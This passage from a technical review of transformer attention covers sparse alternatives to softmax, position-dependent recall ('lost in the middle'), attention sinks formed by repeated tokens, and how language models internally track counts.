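| ASEntmax | 95.3 | 79.7 | 97.4 |

On the needle task, plain α-entmax, which allows zero weights but has no scaling, did almost as poorly as softmax. Combining zero weights with scaling gave the best results in all three columns, but not on every task. When the small models copied sequences 64 times as long as those in training, Scalable-Softmax was right 95.8% of the time, ASEntmax 86.6% and ordinary softmax 85.5%. All the methods failed at sorting 512 tokens. Hu and colleagues also tested DashAttention, a newer design that uses α-entmax to select blocks of text. It found only 13% of single needles at 32,000 tokens and none at 128,000.

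Sparse attention is also harder to implement efficiently. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, points out that alternatives to softmax need special implementations because the fast software most transformers rely on is written for softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues used a fast implementation made for α-entmax, but their largest models are still far smaller than those in commercial use.

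The proof's condition is a more serious limitation for counting, because it requires that few tokens get any weight, while a head that counts has to attend to every item. When all the scores are equal, α-entmax gives each token a weight of $1/n$, as softmax does, so the guarantee against collapse no longer applies. The result may be worse if the scores also depend on distance. Half of the heads in Vasylenko and colleagues' models use ALiBi, which lowers the scores of distant tokens. Combined with α-entmax, this gives no weight to tokens beyond a certain distance, so items past that point would contribute nothing to the head's output. The other heads have no such penalty and can still attend to the whole row.

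*Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) replaces softmax with a threshold that depends on the input's length. Over 99% of the resulting attention weights are zero, yet the method's accuracy on questions about long texts is competitive with other methods. An attention head of this kind suits questions whose answer lies in a few places, but a count can depend on many places in the text.

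Removing the division in softmax, so that attention sums the values instead of averaging them, would address counting more directly. Veličković and colleagues list several kinds of attention that do this, including linear and sigmoid attention, and note that none of them disperses as softmax does. But they make it harder to rank tokens against each other, which retrieval depends on, and they have been less successful than softmax in large models.

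## Why recall depends on where an item sits

Dispersion weakens each token's influence wherever it appears in the input. Language models also recall facts from some positions better than others. The best-known pattern is a U-shaped curve, in which models recall facts well from the start and end of a text and less well from the middle.

### The original finding

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave the chat models of the time 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, one containing the answer and the others on related topics. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and measured how often the models answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages.

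| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across answer positions, and LongChat-13B recovered only slightly when the answer was at the end.

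In a simpler task, the models had to find the value for a random key in a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window was right only 45.6% of the time when the key was at the worst position in the longest list.

### Where the pattern holds

Later measurements often found a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of long-context tests, placed needles at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally recalled the most recent text best, and in long inputs they often recalled the middle better than the start.

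*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) links the U-shape to how full the context window is. Once the input fills more than half of the window, the U-shape fades and accuracy mostly rises towards the end of the text. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an exception. Liu and colleagues' 20 passages filled about 70% of its window and 18% of the window in the version with a larger one, yet the two versions had almost the same curve.

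The effect of position also depends on the task. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025), researchers mixed one negative film review with nine positive ones. In all four model sizes, the negative review's measured effect on the model differed clearly between the ends of the list and the middle. By contrast, *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent relation between an instruction's place in a list of ten and whether models followed it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested five positions in a file of rules for a programming assistant and found no detectable U-shape, though the data could not rule out a small one. The paper suggests that the effect is strongest when a question has a single target in the text.

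Even in simple lookups of a single item, current models may no longer do worse when the item is in the middle of the context. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors in Dai and Fan's table lookups, although that test varied the size of the table rather than the position of the answer. The U-shape is therefore a poor general description of current models. There is better evidence that recall varies with position, but how it varies depends on the model, the context length and the task.

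### Counting the paths to the final vector

The causal mask is one possible cause. A token's information can reach the final position directly or through positions in between, which pick it up in one layer and pass it on in the next. Early tokens have more such routes than late ones.

When a two-layer model reads a text of four tokens, each path goes from a token to some position in the first layer, then to position 4 in the second. The mask allows only steps to the same position or a later one. Token 1 can go through positions 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it has four paths. Token 2 has three, token 3 has two, and token 4 has one. With a third layer, the counts become 10, 6, 3 and 1.

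Barbero and colleagues use these paths to bound how strongly the final vector $y_n$ responds to a small change in the initial vector $v_i$ of token $i$. With one intermediate position between each layer and the next, the bound for $L$ layers is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{n k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

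Each term in the sum is one path, and each factor is the weight of one step. A step's weight is its attention weight divided by a constant, plus one if the step stays at the same position, because the residual stream carries the vector forward. The constant $C$ covers the effects of the MLPs and normalization. Barbero and colleagues call the loss of influence along these paths over-squashing. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, where information from many nodes may have to pass through a few connections.

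The bound relies on two simplifications. It treats layer normalization, which rescales the vectors inside each layer, as division by a constant. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they depend on the tokens.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a token with many paths can still have little influence. A single path can also be strong. Barbero and colleagues write that the last token's information survives only if that token attends strongly to itself in every layer. In their formula, however, the residual stream gives every step on the last token's path a weight of at least one.

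### Adding the residual stream

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that when attention with a causal mask is the only route between layers, the first token ends up with nearly all the influence as the number of layers grows. Trained models don't behave this way, and the main reason appears to be the residual stream, which the proof leaves out.

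In the four-token example, each position spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier positions. With attention alone, token 1's share of the final vector after two layers is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52. In the last column, each layer instead takes half of its output from attention and half from the position's own previous vector.

| Token | Paths | Share, attention alone | Share with residual stream |
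|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The last column is U-shaped under the definition in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026), which requires average influence to be higher in both the first and last parts of a text than in between.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extended this calculation to long texts. With attention alone and equal weights, a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through the text has an influence of

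$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

after $H$ layers, where 1 is the average over the text. One layer gives every position the same influence. After two layers, the influence is 4.6 at 1% of the way through and 0.69 at the halfway point. The residual stream then adds a separate peak at the last token.

Chowdhury compared the theory with a 24-layer Qwen2 model with its initial random weights. Over 2,048 tokens, the model's influence curve was U-shaped, and its ranking of positions matched the predicted ranking with a correlation of 0.99. Removing rotary encoding made almost no difference, so the U-shape in influence doesn't require training or a position encoding.

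Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied a similar theory to trained models and estimated how much attention contributes relative to the residual stream in each layer. They compared predicted and measured influence curves in 30 combinations of models and texts. The distance between two curves reflected how much influence would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. It averaged 0.62 for predictions based on attention alone and 0.09 for their method.

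They also proved that in an infinitely deep model, influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of the attention shares over all layers grows without limit. If that sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence.

### Less processing for late tokens

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes a related disadvantage for late tokens as the "runway problem". Every token passes through the same number of layers, but many later positions can take up an early token's information, combine it with other information and pass it on. The last token has no later positions to do this, and its vector must also take in information from the whole text.

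If this account is right, extra positions after the text should help. Lee points to earlier experiments with pause tokens, blank tokens that give a model more positions to compute with before it answers. These tokens helped more at the end of the input than at the beginning. This fits the account but is weak evidence for a position effect, because more computation could help with facts from anywhere in the text.

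The mask also prevents tokens from using a question that comes after them. When Liu and colleagues put the key before the list as well as after it, all their models found the right value nearly every time, including the one that had dropped to 45.6%. But with Wikipedia passages, repeating the question hardly changed the curve. Putting the question first seems to help more with exact matching than with judging which passage answers it.

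### Recency from encodings and training text

Some position encodings favor recent tokens directly. ALiBi's score penalty of $m$ per position of distance gives the nearest token the advantage within one layer, but across layers the mask's preference for early tokens works against it. Wu and colleagues calculate that after $t$ layers, influence peaks at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

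With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.5, the peak is 49 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, and a larger penalty shortens it. Rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect in an analysis that considers only the slowest-rotating pair of entries.

Barbero and colleagues suggest that models also learn to favor recent tokens from their training text, because these tokens are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. If so, the preference should change with the training task.

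Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, tested this by training models from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order. Another was to repeat only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while those trained on the last items recalled the end best. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had a U-shaped recall curve. A larger Llama model had almost perfect recall throughout the list but began its answers from either end.

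### Experiments that separate the causes

If the causal mask produces the preference for early items, models that read the whole list at once should lack it. Salvatore and colleagues trained a T5 model, whose encoder has no causal mask, to repeat the whole list, and it started from any position about equally often. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right, started from the beginning. Either a causal mask or reading in order can therefore produce this preference. Disrupting attention sinks in the transformers also removed the preference for early items without affecting recall of the last few.

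Liu and colleagues had found something similar in Flan-UL2, another model whose encoder has no causal mask. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between positions in texts no longer than those it was trained on. In longer texts, its accuracy was also lowest for items in the middle, so the U-shape does not require a causal mask.

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training data, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight and give its label. When the answer was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored early items, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. ALiBi's distance penalty and rotary encoding both reduced this bias. The networks favored both ends over the middle, a U-shaped pattern, only when they had a position encoding and the answer in training was always first or last.

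This seems to conflict with the U-shape in Chowdhury's untrained model. However, Wu and colleagues studied networks with no residual stream and measured accuracy rather than influence. Chowdhury also warns that influence doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy. A token with a small influence can still determine the answer if later layers amplify the right part of it.

Training can override much of the architecture's effect on recall. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), further training Mistral 7B on questions whose answers could lie anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens largely removed the weakness in the middle. Among the Llama 2 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the one with 7 billion parameters favored only the end, while those with 13 and 70 billion had a U-shaped curve, although all three have a causal mask and a residual stream. The larger models are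 also deeper, which fits the prediction that depth favors early tokens, but they differ in other ways too.

The architecture therefore makes information at some positions easier for the model to use, and training determines how much of that advantage remains in its answers. Path counting alone does not predict the strong recall of recent text or the differences between models with the same architecture.

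### When length hurts and position does not

A longer input can lower accuracy even when the relevant text stays in a favorable position. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler into short problems, between the information needed to solve them and the question. The problems covered school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). A fourth task, VarSum, listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

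In separate runs, the models had to recite the information and the question word for word before answering. Llama 3.1 8B could do this for 97% of the MMLU problems, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63% to 39% with the filler.

"Perfect retrieval" overstates the results for the other tasks. On VarSum, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, but exact recitation also fell, from 100% to 83%. Failed recitation can explain at most a small part of the drop in accuracy.

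Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with spaces, and in another version they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Finally, they put the spaces before the information, so that the information was right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Filler | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
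|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | 85 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Spaces in between | 48 | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| Masked tokens in between | 50 | 20 | 21 | 50 |
| Spaces before the information | 20 | 7 | 19 | 18 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so dispersion cannot explain the losses in the third row. The remaining difference is the greater distance between the information and the question, which changes the rotations in rotary encoding. In the last row, this distance stays the same, but the model can attend to the extra spaces. Length therefore seems to reduce accuracy in at least two ways. Mistral 7B, the other open model in the study, also lost accuracy on every task in all four versions.

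Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval and 1 on MMLU, and stayed at 100% on VarSum. Gemini 2.0 also stayed at 100% on VarSum and improved by 6 points on GSM8K. But Claude fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies may not have followed the required format. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation in these models, and they ran each experiment only once.

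Shortening the prompt restored much of the lost accuracy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original prompt, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36% to 67% when it first recited the relevant text and then solved the problem in a new prompt containing only that text.

These effects don't explain why many models miscount 50 letters, because even the shortest filler in the study had 3,750 tokens.

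### What uneven recall does to a count

If a model uses part of its context poorly, retrieval suffers only when the answer lies in that part. A model that could use 95% of positions perfectly and the other 5% not at all would still find 95% of randomly placed items. But if it counted 100 targets spread evenly through a text, it would miss about five every time.

Uneven influence can also distort a count without losing any item completely. Suppose a model judged the number of a's in a four-letter text by their combined share of the final vector, using the shares with the residual stream from the earlier table. "b a a b" would give 0.19 + 0.16 = 0.35 and "b b b a" would give 0.39, so the text with one "a" would seem to contain more a's than the text with two. A real model has many heads with different attention patterns and could learn to correct for this, but the correction would have to work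 for every arrangement of the targets.

When all the items are identical, position effects may even help, because the model needs only the sequence's length. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) traces position bias partly to entries in the residual stream that rise or fall steadily with a token's position. A model could use these entries to estimate the sequence's length.

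Random misses are also a poor explanation for how counting breaks down. If a model had an independent 99% chance of registering each item, its chance of registering every item would be 61% in a row of 50 and 37% in a row of 100. Accuracy would decline gradually from the first few items. Claude Fable 5's accuracy instead collapsed within about 30 items, a span over which independent misses would have lowered it only from 80% to 78%. A weak region could cause such a sudden drop only if it appeared abruptly at a certain length. This explanation would also have to account for answers that are too low by exactly 50 or 100.

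## When repeated tokens are treated as the start of the text

In most language models, the first token of a text gets very high attention whatever its content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) gave such tokens the name attention sinks. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 46% of the attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% of those in the 405-billion-parameter model form strong sinks at the first token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

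Tokens in a long run of identical tokens can also become attention sinks. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that ChatGPT drifted into unrelated text after being asked to repeat one word forever. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this drift to the mechanism that creates these sinks.

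### What models use the first token for

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token matches its query. One head in Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it gives most of its weight to the start token, a marker at the beginning of the text. The start token's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A token that absorbs attention in this way, called a sink, lets a head stay inactive when nothing matches its query.

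Barbero and colleagues argue that this keeps the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar after many layers of averaging. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token.

They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while sinks were more common in those trained on longer texts. Some models came to depend on them. In models trained with a start token always in first position, removing that token raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%.

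### How the first token becomes a sink

The causal mask allows the first token to attend only to itself. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this restriction creates the sink. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary texts to attend only to itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads that gave this token, on average, more than 30% of their attention weight rose from 0.1% to 74%. Four other models showed the same effect, though it was weaker in Mistral 7B. Changing the rotary encoding of the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models.

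Yona and colleagues traced the process through the layers of Llama 2 7B. In the first layer, attention heads tend to give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so each head outputs that token's own value, which marks the token for the rest of the network. One neuron in the first layer's MLP, number 912, perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

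In the second layer, two other MLP neurons respond to the mark and add very large numbers to the first token's vector. Later layers give the token high attention. Its key is shorter than other tokens' keys, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains that the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes its attention scores high.

### Why a long run resembles a single token

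The first layer identifies the first token by its attention output, which contains only that token's own value, rather than by its position. A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same output.

Yona and colleagues prove a theorem about a fixed opening followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the final vector at the last copy approaches the vector that the token would have if it were the whole input. In the first layer, all copies have the same value $v$, so only the $k$ tokens of the opening can make the average differ from $v$. If those tokens have values $v_j$ and weights $\alpha_j$, the difference is

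$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \le k} \alpha_j v_j + \Big(1 - \sum_{j \le k} \alpha_j\Big) v - v \Big\rVert \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the maximum length of a value vector, and δ limits how far apart the attention scores can be. The bound shrinks toward zero because dispersion reduces the attention weight on the opening. In later layers, the first few copies still have different vectors from the rest, but their share of the average also shrinks. The representations of long runs of different lengths all approach the same vector, so they also approach each other, as in representational collapse.

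How many copies this takes depends on the scores. The table shows the combined weight of a five-token opening in two invented cases.

| Copies | Opening and copies score equally | Opening tokens score 5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

The last column is closer to what Yona and colleagues describe in Llama 2, where first-layer heads attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. This may be why a sink forms only after hundreds or thousands of copies.

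### Evidence from Llama 2 and other models

Yona and colleagues checked the theorem in Llama 2 by comparing the first attention layer's output for a single token with its output for a sequence containing a start token, a short opening and up to 500 copies of the same token. They used the tokens "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". The difference clearly shrank as the number of copies grew, at lengths well within the model's context window.

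For three repeated words, the vectors in the second layer grew longer with more repetitions, approaching the length of the start token's vector, far above the average for tokens in Shakespeare's plays. In an ablation with 1,200 repetitions, setting the output of the second-layer neurons to zero greatly shortened the vectors of both the start token and the repeated tokens. The same neurons therefore help to lengthen both.

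The researchers found similar neurons in three other models:

| Model | Repetitions needed for a sink | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | third | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | second | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | second | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | second | 2 |

The account is less complete for these models, because only Llama 2's first attention layer behaved as described above. Even in Llama 2, some repeated tokens, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not become sinks. The theorem covers every token, but it describes a limit that a model may not get close to at practical lengths.

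Two studies from 2026 removed the opening, so the text began with the repeated token. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B a row of identical tokens. In ordinary text, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.46, and later ones had lengths of 2.6 to 4.8. In the repeated row, every value vector had a length of about 0.46, so every token resembled a sink. Such tokens can receive attention and still contribute very little to the output.

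Kiya and colleagues ran a similar test with rows of 64 tokens. When all the tokens were identical, every position in Llama 3.2 3B had the extremely large vector entries typical of a sink. When the researchers put one different token in second or third place, the effect largely disappeared from the positions after it. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B behaved similarly, but the pattern was weaker in Mistral 7B and barely present in Pythia 1B. One different token was enough to largely prevent the effect in a short row, whereas in Yona and colleagues' experiments hundreds of copies produced it even after a whole opening of other text.

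### A correction and its side effects

Yona and colleagues propose a small change to the model that stops a sink neuron from turning repeated tokens into sinks. While reading a prompt, the modified model records the neuron's activity at the second token, which is normally not a sink. It then uses that activity at every later position, including those of tokens it generates, and leaves the real first token unchanged.

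Yona and colleagues tested the corrected models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points. Llama 1's score fell by 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and changed by less than 0.3 points on the others. Mistral's scores fell by between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, although Mistral's consistent declines suggest a small but real drop in performance.

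The evidence that the correction stops the drift consists of example outputs, not a measured success rate. The claim that large vectors cause the unrelated text is therefore less certain than the earlier steps of the explanation. The ablation shows only which neurons enlarge the vectors.

The correction is also unlikely to improve counting. It stops the sink neuron from responding to repeated tokens, but the first layer still produces nearly the same average for 500 copies as for 501. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the correction doesn't remove the underlying weakness of transformers with a causal mask.

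### Why sinks explain few counting errors

The median model in Dai and Fan's survey lost count at 50 items, but a sink took 450 to 4,000 repetitions to form in the models that Yona and colleagues examined. Kiya and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both used much shorter rows, with nothing before the repeated token. A counting prompt, however, usually begins with a question. Venkatesh tested five small models and found no unusual concentration of attention on short repeated lists that the models miscounted.

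Separators make this explanation even less likely. In "a, a, a", about half the tokens are commas. If letters and commas get equal weight, the average approaches an even mix of their values, which differs from the value of a single "a". Nothing would then cause the first layer to mark the letters as first tokens. However, Yona and colleagues found that some combinations of different tokens also activate the sink neurons in Llama 2, so separators don't rule out the effect.

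Most models lose count sooner when spaces replace the commas, which usually turns the row into an unbroken run of one token. Either a sink or representational collapse could explain this equally well, but the models still fail after far fewer items than it took for a sink to form in the older models.

Repetition can also affect predictions long before a sink would form. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times, then measured its probability at a blank in a new sentence. In Qwen2.5 14B, the probability peaked at 0.22 after three copies and fell to 0.07 after 30. All 13 models showed some decline, though its size varied widely. Wang does not attribute the decline to attention sinks.

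The explanation fits long copying tasks better. In Chroma's copying test, the Gemini models began to add unrelated text at row lengths similar to those that produce a sink in Llama 1. The evidence is only this similarity in length and symptoms, because outsiders cannot examine the Gemini models' neurons.

### Models with other ways to leave attention unused

Some newer models have a built-in alternative to the first token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models in which each head learns a number $b$ that enters the softmax formula as if it were the score of an extra token:

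$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights on the real tokens now sum to less than one, so a head can leave most of its attention unused. The extra term also helps distinguish a single token from a long run. If $b$ equals the score of each copy, one token gets a total weight of 1/2 and a hundred copies get 100/101, so the outputs differ by a factor of almost two. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss kept its usual sink pattern on a row of identical tokens, while Llama 2 lost it. GPT-2 also kept its sink, because it adds a different vector at each position, which makes the copies differ. The extra term helps little with exact counting, because the total weights for 100 and 101 copies are 0.9901 and 0.9902.

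The learned number doesn't fully replace the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss still produces extremely large values in the start token's vector. DeepSeek-V4 has a similar learned number, but its first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026).

Gated attention multiplies each head's output by numbers between zero and one, which the model computes from the current token's vector, so a head can reduce its output to almost nothing without a sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that gating lowered the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba has since used the method in Qwen3-Next, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026). The reduction may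 depend on scale, since Rizwan, Salam and Uddin could not reproduce it in models with about a million parameters (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

Gating doesn't remove the resemblance between a single token and a long run. In the first layer, all copies of a token have the same vector, so they get the same gate. The gate multiplies two nearly equal averages by the same numbers, so the results are also nearly equal. A gated model may have less need for neurons that turn this resemblance into a sink, but gating adds no information about the length of the run.

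Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offers a rough test of whether gated attention lets a model count further. Rizwan and colleagues describe it as using gated attention in some layers and recurrent layers in the rest. Its context window holds a million tokens. With reasoning off, its counting capacity was close to the median in Dai and Fan's survey, which gives no sign that gated attention helps. The test is rough because the model differs from others in many ways and its developers have not published measurements of its attention sinks.

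## How a running count is formed inside the network

A model that correctly counts a row of a's must build up some quantity as it reads. Linear probes can find quantities that increase along the row, but these may only track token position, which also increases. Researchers therefore also change the quantity and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

### A counter in short lists

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) experimented with lists of one to nine fruits, such as "apple, apple, apple". Their main text model was Qwen2.5 7B. The logit lens was too noisy for numbers, so they built CountScope, which copies the internal vectors of one item from a longer list into a placeholder item in a short prompt. The prompt asks how many items there are, and the model's answer shows which count those vectors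 carry.

In a list of identical fruits, each item's vectors encoded its position in the list. When a placeholder held the third apple's vectors, the model answered 3. It gave the correct position with a probability of almost 1 for the first five items and at least 0.84 for the other four.

The researchers then tested whether the model adds later items to this number. They replaced the vectors of the first few items in one list with those of the last few items in another. Suppose the vectors of the last two items in a seven-item list replace those of the first two in a five-item list. If the model continues from the latest value, the three remaining items bring the count from 7 to 10, although the text still contains five items.

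Hasani and colleagues scored the result by averaging the rise in probability of the expected answer (10 here) and the fall in probability of the original one (5). A complete switch scores 1. Replacing one item scored 0.23, two items 0.90 and three items 0.71. They describe the counter as memoryless because it seems to depend only on the latest value. The low score for a single item suggests that this value is spread over at least two items.

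These scores come from prompts with the question before the list. With the question after the list, the scores were only 0.10 to 0.16, yet Qwen2.5 counted ordinary lists of identical fruits with 92% accuracy in both orders. The model may therefore count differently when it processes the list before the question.

The model seems to base its final answer on the highest count in the list, which isn't always the count at the last item. When the last item of a five-item list received vectors from the end of an eight-item list, the answer tended towards 8. With vectors from the end of a three-item list, it tended towards 4, the count at the item before. When the researchers replaced one item's vectors, this pattern scored 0.54 if the new vectors came from a longer list and 0.25 if they came from a shorter one. With two items, the scores were 0.80 and 0.49.

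In lists with several kinds of fruit, the model kept a separate count for each kind. A fruit's count restarted if that fruit returned after a long enough gap. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple was 4 instead of 6. A model that relied on that value would give the wrong total, which may be one reason mixed sequences are hard to count.

### Counts stored on commas

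The commas also encode a count. Each comma encodes the number of the item that follows it, so the third comma encodes a 4. From the third comma on, CountScope read this number with a probability of at least 0.90, even when all the fruits were different. The fruits were much less informative in those varied lists. CountScope read a 9 from the ninth fruit with a probability of only 0.12, although Qwen2.5 counted the whole list correctly every time.

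To test whether the model uses the commas, the researchers replaced every comma's vectors with those of the first comma. In lists of three identical fruits, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.26. In lists of six or more, the drop was at least 0.97.

Qwen2.5 can still count without commas. When the researchers removed them from lists of identical fruits, its accuracy was 97% to 100%, slightly higher than before, while Llama 3's fell from 94% to between 19% and 25%. When random separators replaced some of the commas, Qwen2.5 was right only 8% of the time, so an unfamiliar separator can reduce accuracy more than having no separator. If larger models also store part of the count on separators, this could help explain why a section sign sharply reduces some models' capacity and leaves others unaffected.

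### Whether depth sets the limit

Higher counts appeared in later layers. When the researchers copied an item's vectors from only the lower layers, CountScope could read a count of 1 starting at about layer 5 of 28, but a count of 9 only starting at about layer 16. They conclude that the number of layers limits how far a model can count.

A transformer's structure gives this idea some support. Attention in one layer can use only what the previous layer produced. If the model computed each item's count by adding one to the previous item's count, each addition would need another layer, and a 28-layer model could make at most 28 additions.

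This rule doesn't hold for larger models. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and loses count at about 28 items, while Gemma 4 26B has 30 layers and can count to about 70, so Gemma 4 must combine several items within a single layer at least some of the time. Depth may limit a counter that adds one at a time, but it doesn't predict which of these models can count higher.

### A count that works: where to break a line

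*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Such text is common in training data, for example in email archives and source code, while long rows of identical letters are not.

To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. It isn't given the number of characters in each token. In one example, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters with its space and period, bringing the line to 52, so the model should start a new line.

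The researchers averaged the model's vectors at each count from 1 to 150 characters. In an early layer, these averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. A curve keeps neighboring counts distinguishable while using few dimensions and vectors of similar length. Keeping 150 points far enough apart on a straight line would require some very long vectors, and the model's normalization steps would remove much of the difference in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

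Attention heads can also rotate a curve to compare two counts. As a simplified example, suppose the model represents a count of $c$ characters as a point on a circle at angle $c\theta$ and a line width of $w$ at angle $w\theta$. A head that turns the count by a further $\varepsilon\theta$ produces a score proportional to

$$\cos\big((w-c-\varepsilon)\theta\big)$$

Within one turn of the circle, the head's attention score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain on the line, whatever the line width. Claude 3.5 Haiku has several of these heads, with different offsets $\varepsilon$. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

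The count starts from the line break before the current line. Each early counting head gives nearly all its attention to that break for the first few tokens of the line, then spreads it over the tokens that follow. The share left on the break shows roughly how many tokens have passed. The heads convert this to characters at about four per token and adjust for longer or shorter words. A start token can help a model count identical letters in the same way. For line lengths, several heads cover different distances, so the model doesn't depend on one very small share of attention.

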